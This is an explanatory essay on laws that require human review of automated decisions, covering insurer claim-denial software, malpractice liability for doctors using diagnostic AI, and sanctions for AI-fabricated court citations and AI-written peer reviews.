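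On a plain reading, PxDx would break the Texas rule, because the software picks the claims to refuse and therefore makes at least part of the decision. An insurer could argue that legislators meant to allow recommendations that a doctor then approves, because they removed the words "suggest" and "recommend" from the prohibition. It could also argue that PxDx is "administrative support", which the law allows automated systems to provide but does not define. Cigna's description of PxDx as a simple sorting process would fit that exception rather well. If either argument succeeded, the new Texas rule would not require the doctor to spend more than 1.2 seconds on a case, although older Texas rules on reviewers would still apply.

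Nebraska chose the weakest restriction. Under its statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Nebraska Statutes § 44-5443* (2026), an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm" may not be the sole basis of a decision to refuse, delay or change care. PxDx relies on a list of matching codes, which is probably not AI-based, so the rule might not cover it. If it did, the insurer could argue that the refusal also rested on its written coverage policy and its doctor's approval. The word "solely" in Europe's GDPR raises the same problem.

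Other parts of the Nebraska law do more for the patient. According to Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska, an insurer that worked on the law with the state's doctors and hospitals, only a physician may deny advance approval, and that physician must discuss the denial with the treating doctor on request. Another physician in a similar specialty must review any appeal. A physician who hasn't read the file would struggle to discuss the case with the patient's own doctor, but the discussion happens only if someone asks for it.

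Arizona's bill was originally about AI, but legislators removed the references to it. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), a survey of new laws, reports that before a plan refuses a claim as medically unnecessary, its medical director must individually review the refusal, using independent medical judgment and "without relying solely on recommendations from any other source." The law took effect in July 2026. Batch signing violates it because the director does not review each refusal. Insurers also cannot avoid the rule by arguing that their software isn't AI, since it applies equally to recommendations from software, nurses and outside contractors. Of the five laws, it comes closest to purely placing a duty on a named person.

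Maryland's law resembles California's but is less specific about the reviewer. Software must draw on the individual patient's history and may not replace the judgment of health care providers. Insurers must also tell the state every quarter whether they used such software in denying coverage.

In practice, a full ban and a sole-basis ban differ largely in what a regulator has to prove. Under a full ban, the regulator has to show that the software took part in the refusal, which the insurer's computer records should reveal. Under a sole-basis ban, the regulator has to show that nothing else contributed, and an insurer can nearly always point to something. Even legislative staff confuse the two kinds of ban. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) describes California's law as a rule against using AI as the "sole means" of refusing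 care, although the statute has no such limit.

A full ban can block useful software that a duty on the reviewer would allow. If "partly" covers recommendations, a Texas insurer cannot use software that spots unnecessary treatment, even if the software is more accurate than the doctors and a doctor reads every file. Arizona's medical director may use that software as long as the director also examines the case. The weakness of Arizona's rule is that outsiders cannot easily observe independent judgment, as Obidzinski and Oytana pointed out about mental effort in general. A director who reads each file for three minutes and always agrees with the software may be exercising judgment or showing automation bias.

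### Why insurers put up little resistance

These laws mostly restrict refusals. In California, ordinary staff may approve a request, and the law does not stop software from doing so. The ban applies only when the insurer denies, delays or changes the care.

A ban on automated refusals suits insurers well because it allows the use of AI that most of them want. In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, published a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states. The Kansas Legislative Research Department reports that 68% of the surveyed companies selling major medical insurance to individuals were using or exploring AI to approve treatment requests in advance, while only 12% were using or exploring it to refuse them. Under such a ban, insurers can still cut staff costs on the easy cases while their doctors spend their time on the rest.

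The asymmetry also makes sense as policy. An insurer has its own reason to prevent wrongful approvals, because it pays for them. But the patient pays when software wrongly refuses a test, and Cigna expected 95% of patients not to appeal.

The industry's objections in California were narrow. Three insurers' associations opposed SB 1120 unless legislators amended it. According to the California Legislature's committee analysis, they acknowledged in their letter that much of the bill appeared to mirror federal guidelines on AI. They asked legislators to remove a clause requiring the reviewer to have the same specialty as the treating doctor, arguing that it would add costs. The final law does not contain the clause. In Nebraska, Blue Cross and Blue Shield welcomed that state's law as a product of consensus.

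Insurers have fought harder against rules that could spread nationally. In 2025 a committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators considered a model law on AI in claims decisions. The American Medical Association supported limits, while insurance representatives called the idea premature. The commissioners' association had already issued a model bulletin on AI, and 24 states had adopted it by August 2025. The bulletin only reminds insurers of existing law and sets out what regulators expect.

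Letting software approve claims but not deny them has one drawback, because the doctor who receives the remaining claims knows that the software declined to approve them. Cigna defends PxDx by saying it works this way, paying matched claims at once and sending the others to a medical director. A state that allows automated approval therefore has to control what the doctor does with the remaining claims. Arizona's rule does this directly, while Nebraska's ban on using AI as the sole basis for a denial does not.

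### Patients whom state law does not reach

Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna only to process the claims. These self-insured plans cover most American workers who have health coverage through a job. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefits, overrides state laws that relate to employers' plans. It makes an exception for state laws that regulate insurance, but it bars states from treating a self-insured plan as an insurer.

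ERISA's exception for insurance allowed part of the California case to continue. Cigna argued that ERISA overrode the state rule requiring a physician's decision. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed, because the rule changes what insurers may sell. Californians can no longer accept a lower premium for a policy that lets someone other than a qualified professional judge medical necessity, so their entitlement to a qualified professional's decision is inalienable. The rule does not cover employers that pay their own claims, so the same software and medical directors can review their workers' claims without the same protection.

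Workers in self-insured plans can still rely on whatever their plan promises. The patients' other surviving claim rests on ERISA, which requires a company that administers a plan to follow the plan's terms. A worker in a self-insured plan should be able to make the same claim if the plan's documents promise that a medical director will decide. But an employer could presumably remove that promise when it next revises the plan. Federal rules on benefit claims require a self-insured plan to consult a qualified health professional about a refusal based on medical judgment, but only if the patient appeals.

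The gap lets employers avoid state law by insuring themselves. If genuine review by doctors raised the cost of insurance, employers could switch to self-insurance to avoid the expense, and insurers subject to the law would lose their business. The saving on doctors' time alone is probably too small to persuade many employers, but they could save considerably more if more claims were refused.

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the federal government funds for older and disabled Americans. Since January 2024, a separate federal rule has allowed them to use AI in coverage decisions, but a decision on medical necessity must rest on "the circumstances of each specific individual," and a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review it. Signing the output of a matching list would not meet the first requirement, and 1.2 seconds is hardly enough time to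 meet the second. In June 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and a bipartisan group in Congress asked the agency that runs Medicare to go further and prohibit the use of AI in denials until it had examined the tools. The agency proposed some additional safeguards that November but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

In 2023, families of Medicare Advantage patients sued UnitedHealth, another large insurer, in Minnesota. They allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to cut off payment for rehabilitation against the advice of the patients' doctors, and that the tool has a 90% error rate. They infer this rate from how often patients win their appeals, which probably overstates the errors, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. In February 2025 the court allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith to proceed. It also excused the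 patients from finishing Medicare's appeals process first, because the delay could do irreparable harm. As in the ERISA claim against Cigna, the patients are trying to hold the insurer to its own promises.

### Measuring the effect

It is too early to tell whether the new laws have changed how often insurers refuse claims or how often patients win on appeal. The Texas law covers only plans issued or renewed since January 2026, and Arizona's has been in force since July. There is also no good record of what insurers did before. The Texas Legislative Budget Board could not estimate the cost of SB 815 in its March 2025 *Fiscal Note* because nobody knew how much managed care companies used automated systems. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, 61% of physicians said they were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing refusals, but the survey figure does not show whether refusals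 rose.

Some better evidence should come from Maryland's quarterly reports, which will show how often insurers use software in denials, and from California's regulator, which must discuss compliance with SB 1120 in its reports on periodic inspections.

A lower refusal rate would still be hard to interpret. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims because a proper review would have cost more than the test. If a law forced insurers to return to that practice, refusals would fall sharply even if their doctors read no more files. Patients would receive more of the care their own doctors ordered, but some of it would be unnecessary and would raise everyone's premiums.

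Review times and the rate at which doctors overrule the software would be more informative. Cigna already had figures for its review times in 2022. California and Texas let their regulators inspect insurers' software, but neither law requires insurers to report review times or overrule rates.

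## Medical diagnosis: what malpractice law rewards

Cigna's patients are suing over how the company made its decisions, whereas a patient whose doctor misses a tumor sues over an injury, under malpractice law. Courts developed that law long before any clinic used AI. It holds a named person responsible for the diagnosis but does not ban delegation. A doctor may adopt a machine's answer wholesale if a competent colleague might have done the same. Whether doctors keep making the decision themselves therefore depends on which choices expose them to liability.

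### How a claim works

To win a malpractice case, a patient must prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused an injury. A doctor takes on this duty by treating the patient and breaches it by falling below the standard of care. The breach must more likely than not have caused the injury, so a careless doctor whose patient is unharmed is not liable.

In the United States, a lay jury usually decides whether the doctor breached the duty of care, after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles the question. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) draw this contrast in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* because jurors and experts might react differently to AI advice.

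Courts determine the standard of care, which changes over time, either by custom (what most doctors do) or by what a reasonable doctor would do, even if most don't. Outside medicine, American courts have long been suspicious of custom. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge whose formula Mayrhofer uses, held the owner of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* negligent for sending it to sea without a working radio, although tugs did not generally carry one. Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

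Courts deferred to doctors' customs for longer than to those of other industries. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington held that an eye patient under 40 should have had a cheap glaucoma test, even though doctors did not routinely test people of that age. Critics attacked the ruling, and no other court followed it directly. But by 2009 almost half of the states had adopted a reasonable-care standard for physicians, according to *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019).

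New technology can quickly become part of the standard of care. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used x-rays only as a matter of extreme care, and it refused to treat the lack of one as clear negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. Lawsuits have also followed sooner with each newer kind of scan. In Cook County, Illinois, the first suit came more than ten years after ultrasound arrived, eight years after CT and four after MRI, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

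A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI can follow or overrule it, and the AI can be right or wrong.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor followed it | Correct diagnosis, no claim | Possible injury. The doctor can point out that the AI agreed |
| The doctor overruled it | Possible injury. The file contains a correct warning that the doctor dismissed | Correct diagnosis, no claim |

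Malpractice law applies only when a patient has been injured. A doctor who rightly overrules the AI prevents an injury, so nobody sues and the doctor gains no legal benefit. The legal pressure on doctors depends on whether juries are harder on those who follow bad AI advice or those who reject good AI advice.

### The prediction that doctors will leave the decision

Froomkin and Kerr are law professors and Pineau is a computer scientist. They assumed that machines would one day diagnose better than physicians in at least some specialties, and worked out what would follow under existing law.

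They expect the standard of care to change first. Hospitals are slow to adopt many new treatments because the equipment is expensive, staff need training, or the treatment has risks. Diagnostic software has few of these drawbacks. It can run on a distant computer and read any scan that a hospital can digitize. Once the software is demonstrably better, a hospital that relies on its doctors alone will have no good excuse for using the less accurate method, and it will lose in court when a patient is harmed. Insurers and hospitals will then insist on the software.

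If a diagnostic machine has a much better record than physicians, a physician who overrides it takes what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". Similarly, in aviation law, a court may infer negligence from evidence that a pilot switched off the autopilot in a crisis. A doctor who accepted an absurd diagnosis would still be negligent, so doctors would keep a role in catching obvious errors.

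Financial incentives then push in the same direction. At first a hospital pays for the software and for the same number of doctors to check it, so its costs rise. To save money, it has to employ fewer doctors and have each one review more cases. Their reviews become less careful while their liability stays the same, which puts them in what Elish called a moral crumple zone. Eventually the doctors rebel, the cost of their insurance cancels out the savings, or the software becomes reliable enough for hospitals to remove the doctors.

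Froomkin and colleagues worry about the long-run effects of AI diagnosis, even if patients might seem better off. These systems learn from human diagnoses and their results. If nearly all new records come from AI decisions, a systematic mistake could go unnoticed, because nobody would be treating similar patients differently and there would be fewer specialists able to spot it.

Courts can keep holding doctors to a technology after the evidence for it has weakened, as happened with electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labor. Early studies suggested that monitoring would halve deaths during birth, and it became standard. Later studies undermined that claim, but juries kept finding against doctors who had not used it properly or at all.

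The argument assumes that AI will diagnose better than doctors, which has partly come true. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, the Oxford legal scholar Berz (2026) cites a Microsoft system that diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies correctly, while experienced physicians managed less than a quarter of that rate. Berz also cites a study in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. In another study, with more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone because they made different mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues expected a period in which the combination does best, and during that period ordinary malpractice law will require it. They are concerned about what happens once the doctor no longer improves the diagnosis.

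Froomkin and colleagues considered several remedies. A tax on diagnostic AI would deprive patients of better diagnoses. Excusing doctors who don't use AI would do the same, and would leave the financial pressure in place. A narrower exception would excuse doctors who overrule the AI unless the decision was grossly negligent, but would still hold them liable for failing to overrule it when necessary. They thought this would lead doctors to overrule the AI too freely.

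Froomkin and colleagues would prefer statutes or courts to define the standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a human doctor. A hospital that used the AI alone would then fall below the standard, however accurate the AI was. A doctor who overruled the AI would have to justify the decision on the facts, as with any other medical judgment. Froomkin and colleagues admit that this would be expensive and that some patients might no longer be able to afford care.

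### What mock jurors punish

Also in 2019, the American scholar W. Nicholson Price and his co-authors argued that malpractice law would have the opposite effect, because courts favor doctors who stick to standard care. A doctor who followed an AI's recommendation of an unusual treatment for a particular patient would risk liability, so doctors would ignore the advice that made the AI useful.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care. When it recommended standard care, participants thought better of doctors who accepted the advice than of those who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard care, the doctor's choice made no meaningful difference to their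 judgments.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, with German adults, and with physicians at four German university hospitals. The physicians stood in for the experts whom German judges appoint. In the story, the doctor of a woman with ovarian cancer, Ella, consults the hospital's usual AI system about her chemotherapy dose. The doctor gives a standard or a nonstandard dose, and it harms her. Participants imagined that Ella had sued and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

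| Group | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted nonstandard advice | Rejected nonstandard advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

Every group rated a doctor who rejected standard advice below one who accepted it. The gap was about 0.7 points among Americans and German physicians and 0.5 among German adults, a moderate effect of roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. All the averages were above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on the whole leaned toward seeing even the least popular decision as defensible.

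Americans rated the same treatment higher when the AI had recommended it. The nonstandard dose, which a doctor gives by either rejecting standard advice or accepting nonstandard advice, was rated 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, and so was the standard dose. A doctor who follows nonstandard advice therefore loses some credit for departing from standard care but gains slightly more from agreeing with the AI, which is why accepting and rejecting such advice were rated about equally.

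Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. The evidence is good for American laypeople, among whom the result has now held up twice, but weaker for German physicians. With only 248 physicians, the difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.7 points in favor of accepting. The physicians may prefer doctors who follow the AI, whatever it recommends.

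The experiment has other limits. Everyone read the same cancer story, and nobody heard witnesses or deliberated with other jurors. Under rules set in advance, the researchers excluded almost half of the Americans they recruited, either for failing attention checks or for not finishing.

Radiologists face a more direct comparison, because a jury can see from the AI's marks on a scan exactly what the doctor missed. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment on this in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two cases, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer. Some read nothing about AI. The rest learned either that an AI had also missed the problem or that it had found it, and some of them also learned how often the AI was wrong.

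Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that just over 56% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case when there was no AI. Half did so when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. Bernstein calls the increase when the AI found the bleed an "AI penalty". A radiologist who misses the same bleed is considerably more likely to lose if software had caught it.

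Those figures allow a rough calculation of the legal pressure on a doctor who disagrees with an AI. Let *p* be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the AI is right about this patient. Following the AI leads to an injury with probability 1 − *p*, and overruling it with probability *p*. Suppose juries find against the doctor in half of the injuries from following the AI and three-quarters of those from overruling it. Following is then legally safer when 0.75*p* is greater than 0.5(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 40%. A doctor who thinks there is a 55% chance that the AI is wrong would still run less legal risk by following it.

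In radiology, injuries differ in how serious they are and how likely they are to lead to a lawsuit, and missed findings produce more claims than false alarms do. A radiologist therefore risks little by reporting something the software didn't flag, but a good deal by dismissing something it did. Malpractice law probably pushes radiologists to accept the AI's warnings much more than its all-clears.

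Part of the problem is that juries see an unrepresentative sample of disagreements. In Berz's example, 1% of the women screened for breast cancer have it, and the test detects 90% of cancers but wrongly flags 9% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, it flags 9 with cancer and about 89 without, so a doctor who doubts a given flag is usually right. But only the patients whose doctors were wrong to doubt it go to court, and by then everyone knows where to look. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once jurors have been shown an abnormality they can see for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it.

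Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong helps the doctor, though how much depends on the case. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they learned how often the AI's all-clears were wrong. The effect was smaller when the radiologist had overruled the AI's correct warning about lung cancer, where learning how often its warnings were false lowered the share from 78.7% to 73.1%, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

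The way the radiologist works can matter more. In a later experiment, described in the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain bleed an AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist saw no bleed, and the hospital gave a blood-thinning drug that caused irreversible brain damage. Among jurors told that the radiologist had examined the scan once, with the AI's result already on display, nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care. That share was 53% among jurors told that the radiologist had examined the scan first without the AI and then again with it, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

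The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions. Jurors were giving credit for independent judgment, which a rule for human decisions is meant to protect. Mayrhofer's proposal that employees write down their own view before they see the machine's output would therefore also give a doctor a better defense.

### Whether doctors do overrule the machine

An independent first look matters because AI advice changes how doctors read images. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, compared the same radiologists' readings with and without AI. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of cancers. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented its result. Their false alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI wrongly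 reported an abnormality.

These are large effects from a small study. A false alarm rate of 51.4% is also far too high for ordinary practice, so the radiologists were probably working with difficult images or expecting to find cancers. The comparison covers only cases where the AI was wrong, so we can't tell from it whether radiologists do better with the AI overall. But those are the cases where a human check is supposed to help. None of these radiologists faced a lawsuit, so malpractice incentives would add to a deference that already exists without them.

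Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 staff, including eight radiologists, before Glasgow hospitals introduced software called qXR, and interviewed 14 of them again at least five months later (*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*). qXR marks chest X-rays that may show lung cancer so that radiologists can report on them first, but a radiologist still reads every image.

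Before the software arrived, liability was the staff's main legal worry, and one radiologist said it made some colleagues feel "slightly vulnerable". Afterwards, the radiologists said they had soon become comfortable overriding the software. They could see the patient's history and earlier X-rays, which the software had no access to, and they no longer thought using it increased their risk of liability.

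Their confidence came partly from the software's weaknesses. One radiologist, who had found several cancers that the software missed, said that more than 90% of what it flagged was not significant. People find it easy to overrule a machine that they often catch making mistakes. Froomkin and colleagues are concerned with a machine that is nearly always right, unlike the software in Glasgow.

Even so, the software influenced people who felt free to disagree with it. One radiologist described asking a colleague for a second opinion on X-rays of young patients because the AI had called them abnormal. Without the AI, the radiologist would have reported them as normal. Another had seen doctors order a CT scan based on the software's report without looking at the image for long enough. Steel and colleagues interviewed volunteers, so the study mostly leaves out staff who refused to use the software,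 and no one in it had yet gone through a lawsuit over the software.

### Does better accuracy create a duty to obey?

The experiments measure how people react to a doctor's choice, but judges can still decide, as a matter of law, what doctors must do. Berz argues that judges should not require doctors to follow an AI merely because it is more accurate on average.

Berz writes about English law, where judges decide malpractice cases without a jury. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also be logically defensible. A doctor who declines to use an AI is therefore not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would also decline, for logically defensible reasons.

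Berz's main argument is that an AI system's average performance doesn't establish how well it would do in a particular case. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the patient's own doctor. It may also do worse for patients who are rare in its training data, such as members of a racial minority, even while it does better overall. A patient who sues has to show that the AI's advantage would have made the difference for them, with their doctor. Berz thinks patients can rarely show this.

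Under Berz's approach, a doctor could still have a duty to follow the AI, but only if regulators have approved the system and a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the National Health Service, has recommended it for that use. The doctor must also be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system gave its answer. A doctor who departs from that answer would then need a reason grounded in evidence, not just unease. Accepting an answer that conflicts with the patient's symptoms could also be negligent.

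This is a persuasive account of what English judges could do, but it offers less protection in the United States. An American juror who has seen the AI's correct warning on the screen may not care much how this radiologist differs from the average one. Berz's conditions are also temporary, because systems will win approval and endorsement, and doctors who want to depart from them will then have to explain why. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision, and repeats the warning that doctors may become liable for ignoring AI once it is part of the standard of care.

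Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that the law is wrong to resist AI where it outperforms human decision-makers. She thinks people should have a right to demand AI in those cases, institutions should have a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. Her examples include the diagnosis of skin cancer, breast cancer and diseases of the retina. Aviation already has a rule of this kind, which lets airliners fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their autopilots are in control.

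Lobel argues that lawmakers compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with people. They ask whether the software is opaque, biased or hard to correct, but seldom ask the same about a tired physician. That is a fair challenge to Berz, who wants an AI's answer to be explainable before a doctor has to follow it. Doctors can always give reasons, but those reasons may not describe how they reached the diagnosis. Lobel also cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide, and she thinks that laws requiring a human encourage this.

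Berz and Lobel disagree most sharply about patients whom the AI serves badly. Berz holds that better average accuracy does not justify exposing an identifiable minority to more misdiagnoses. Lobel would presumably answer that human doctors also serve some groups badly, and that AI and doctors have to be compared group by group. If the AI were better for every identifiable group, Berz's objection would be much weaker, and the case for involving a doctor would rest on Froomkin's worry about future knowledge or on the value of having someone who can give an answer.

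### What a rule for doctors would need

Lobel's proposal would take the final decision from the doctor by law. Froomkin's would keep the doctor involved through a standard of care that requires AI plus meaningful human review. This approach uses liability to serve the same purpose as a ban on delegation to AI, but it works only if patients can win their cases.

A patient whose hospital skipped the review could easily prove a breach, but causation would be harder, because the patient must show that a real review would more likely than not have caught the AI's mistake. In the pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists still noticed between two-thirds and four-fifths of the cancers that the AI had wrongly dismissed, so a patient might well succeed. But in the first version of the invented insurance firm, the employee's check caught only one AI error in six. If doctors would catch fewer than half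 of the mistakes an AI still makes, most patients would lose on causation, and a hospital could skip the review with little risk of liability. Where the human check makes results worse, that risk would be even lower.

A rule that lasts beyond that point has to work even when no patient has been injured. A medical board or hospital regulator could require a doctor to read the scan before seeing the AI's result, and could check the computer's records to confirm the order. The mock jurors' reaction suggests that doctors would gain some legal protection by complying. Records would also help the patients who do sue. Berz points to English cases in which judges viewed a defendant's evidence more skeptically because the defendant had failed to keep records or carry out required tests. Berz thinks judges could do the same when a hospital keeps no log of how its doctors weighed the AI's advice.

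The doctor also has to be able to disagree with the AI without unreasonable legal risk. Judges could start by letting jurors hear how often the AI's warnings are false, which requires no change to the standard of care. The lung cancer figures suggest that this would help only a little. Protecting doctors who overrule the AI from liability for anything short of gross negligence would help more, but some doctors would confidently reject a correct diagnosis, harm the patient, and face no consequences.

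All of this takes time that hospitals have to pay for. The Glasgow radiologist who dismissed most of the software's flags estimated that considering them might reduce the number of reports completed in a week from 1,500 to 1,400, and reading every scan twice would presumably take longer. A specialty-wide standard of care would put competing hospitals under the same obligation. But a hospital could still keep its radiologists on staff and double the number of scans each one has to review.

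## Court filings and peer reviews: signed work written by AI

Lawyers and scientific reviewers both take responsibility for expert writing that a chatbot can now produce in seconds. An invented court case is much easier to catch than a misread scan, because anyone with a legal database can look it up. A misread scan may not lead to a lawsuit for years, and a jury then has to work out how carefully the radiologist looked. Courts have dealt with AI-written filings almost entirely by punishing whoever signed them. In peer review, one leading 2026 conference also relied on holding reviewers responsible, while another banned most of its reviewers from using AI.

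### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing, or the party to sign if they have no lawyer. Whoever submits the filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe that it has no improper purpose, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will.

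A lawyer's signature on a court filing does not certify that the lawyer wrote it. Lawyers have always signed drafts by junior colleagues, and Rule 11 applies in the same way to a chatbot's draft.

A judge who suspects a breach can order the signer to explain, and can impose whatever penalty will deter a repeat. If the other side asks for a penalty, the signer first gets 21 days to withdraw the filing. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility. Most US states have a similar rule. In England the duty comes from a lawyer's professional obligations to the court, and the High Court warned in June 2025 that citing fake cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

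The best-known American example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, records that the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them in June 2023. The judge also ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

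Using a reputable tool is no defense. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that the risk remains with such tools, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product the legal publisher Westlaw sells to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. It also describes a 2026 rule change in one southern state that requires court filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a special certificate for AI use but declined to adopt one.

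### Counting the fakes

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It held 712 cases at the end of 2025, 1,455 on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10. The list grew by about five cases a day both before and after May.

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 American entries. Lawyers were involved in 587 of them: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Courts ordered payments in 158 of these, counting both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. The median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left in the legal claims those cases were supposed to support.

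Nonfinancial penalties can hurt a lawyer more than fines. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs. In New York, a judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations. The judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Such orders give opposing lawyers a financial reason to check citations.

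The harshest recent penalty came from the Supreme Court of Ohio, which indefinitely suspended the Cleveland attorney Arleesha Wilson on November 24, 2026. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), Wilson cited four nonexistent cases in a 2025 brief in a lawsuit against the city of Cleveland. The city alerted the court about two weeks later. When asked for copies of the cases, Wilson sent 1,395 pages of other cases, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked about it at a hearing. The federal court fined her $7,500 in October 2025. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

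Wilson also owed $625,000 to former clients who had won a malpractice case against her, and she was suspended over several such matters as well as the fake citations. Her case still illustrates Shavell's point about people who cannot pay. Owing another few thousand dollars means little to someone with debts of more than $647,000, but a suspension stops them from practicing.

A $3,000 fine may do little to deter even a lawyer who can pay it. Suppose checking a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour. Skipping the check saves $900, so the fine outweighs the saving only if more than 30% of unchecked briefs lead to one. Below that rate, deterrence has to come from embarrassment and the threat to the lawyer's license.

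The database doesn't show that these penalties fail, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI. Lawyer entries rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025, but if AI drafting grew by more than that, the share of AI-drafted filings that got a lawyer into trouble fell. Courts and opponents have also learned to look for fakes, and Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically, so some of the increase may come from better detection.

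The list includes warnings, and only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction. Of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves, who also sign under Rule 11 but have no license to lose and may not know that chatbots invent cases.

Courts are catching invented cases rather than unread briefs, which is the more serious limit for the question of who decides. A lawyer who signs an accurate AI brief without reading it has skipped the inquiry that Rule 11 requires, but nobody is likely to notice. If AI systems stop inventing citations, there will be fewer sanctions whether or not lawyers have started reading what they sign.

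### Two conferences, two rules

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, which ask other researchers to judge each submission. A good review takes hours, and most reviewers are unpaid. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. To find enough reviewers, it requires qualified authors to review other people's papers in return, and calls them reciprocal reviewers.

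The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let reviewers for its 2026 meeting use AI if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for whatever they posted. In November 2025 ICLR warned that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

ICLR wanted to avoid punishing reviewers who had used AI to improve their writing but had judged the paper themselves. It ran two AI detectors over all 76,139 reviews and told the area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated. The chairs then decided whether each of those reviews was poor. ICLR later said it would drop reviewers whom chairs had repeatedly flagged for low quality, but did not say how many there were.

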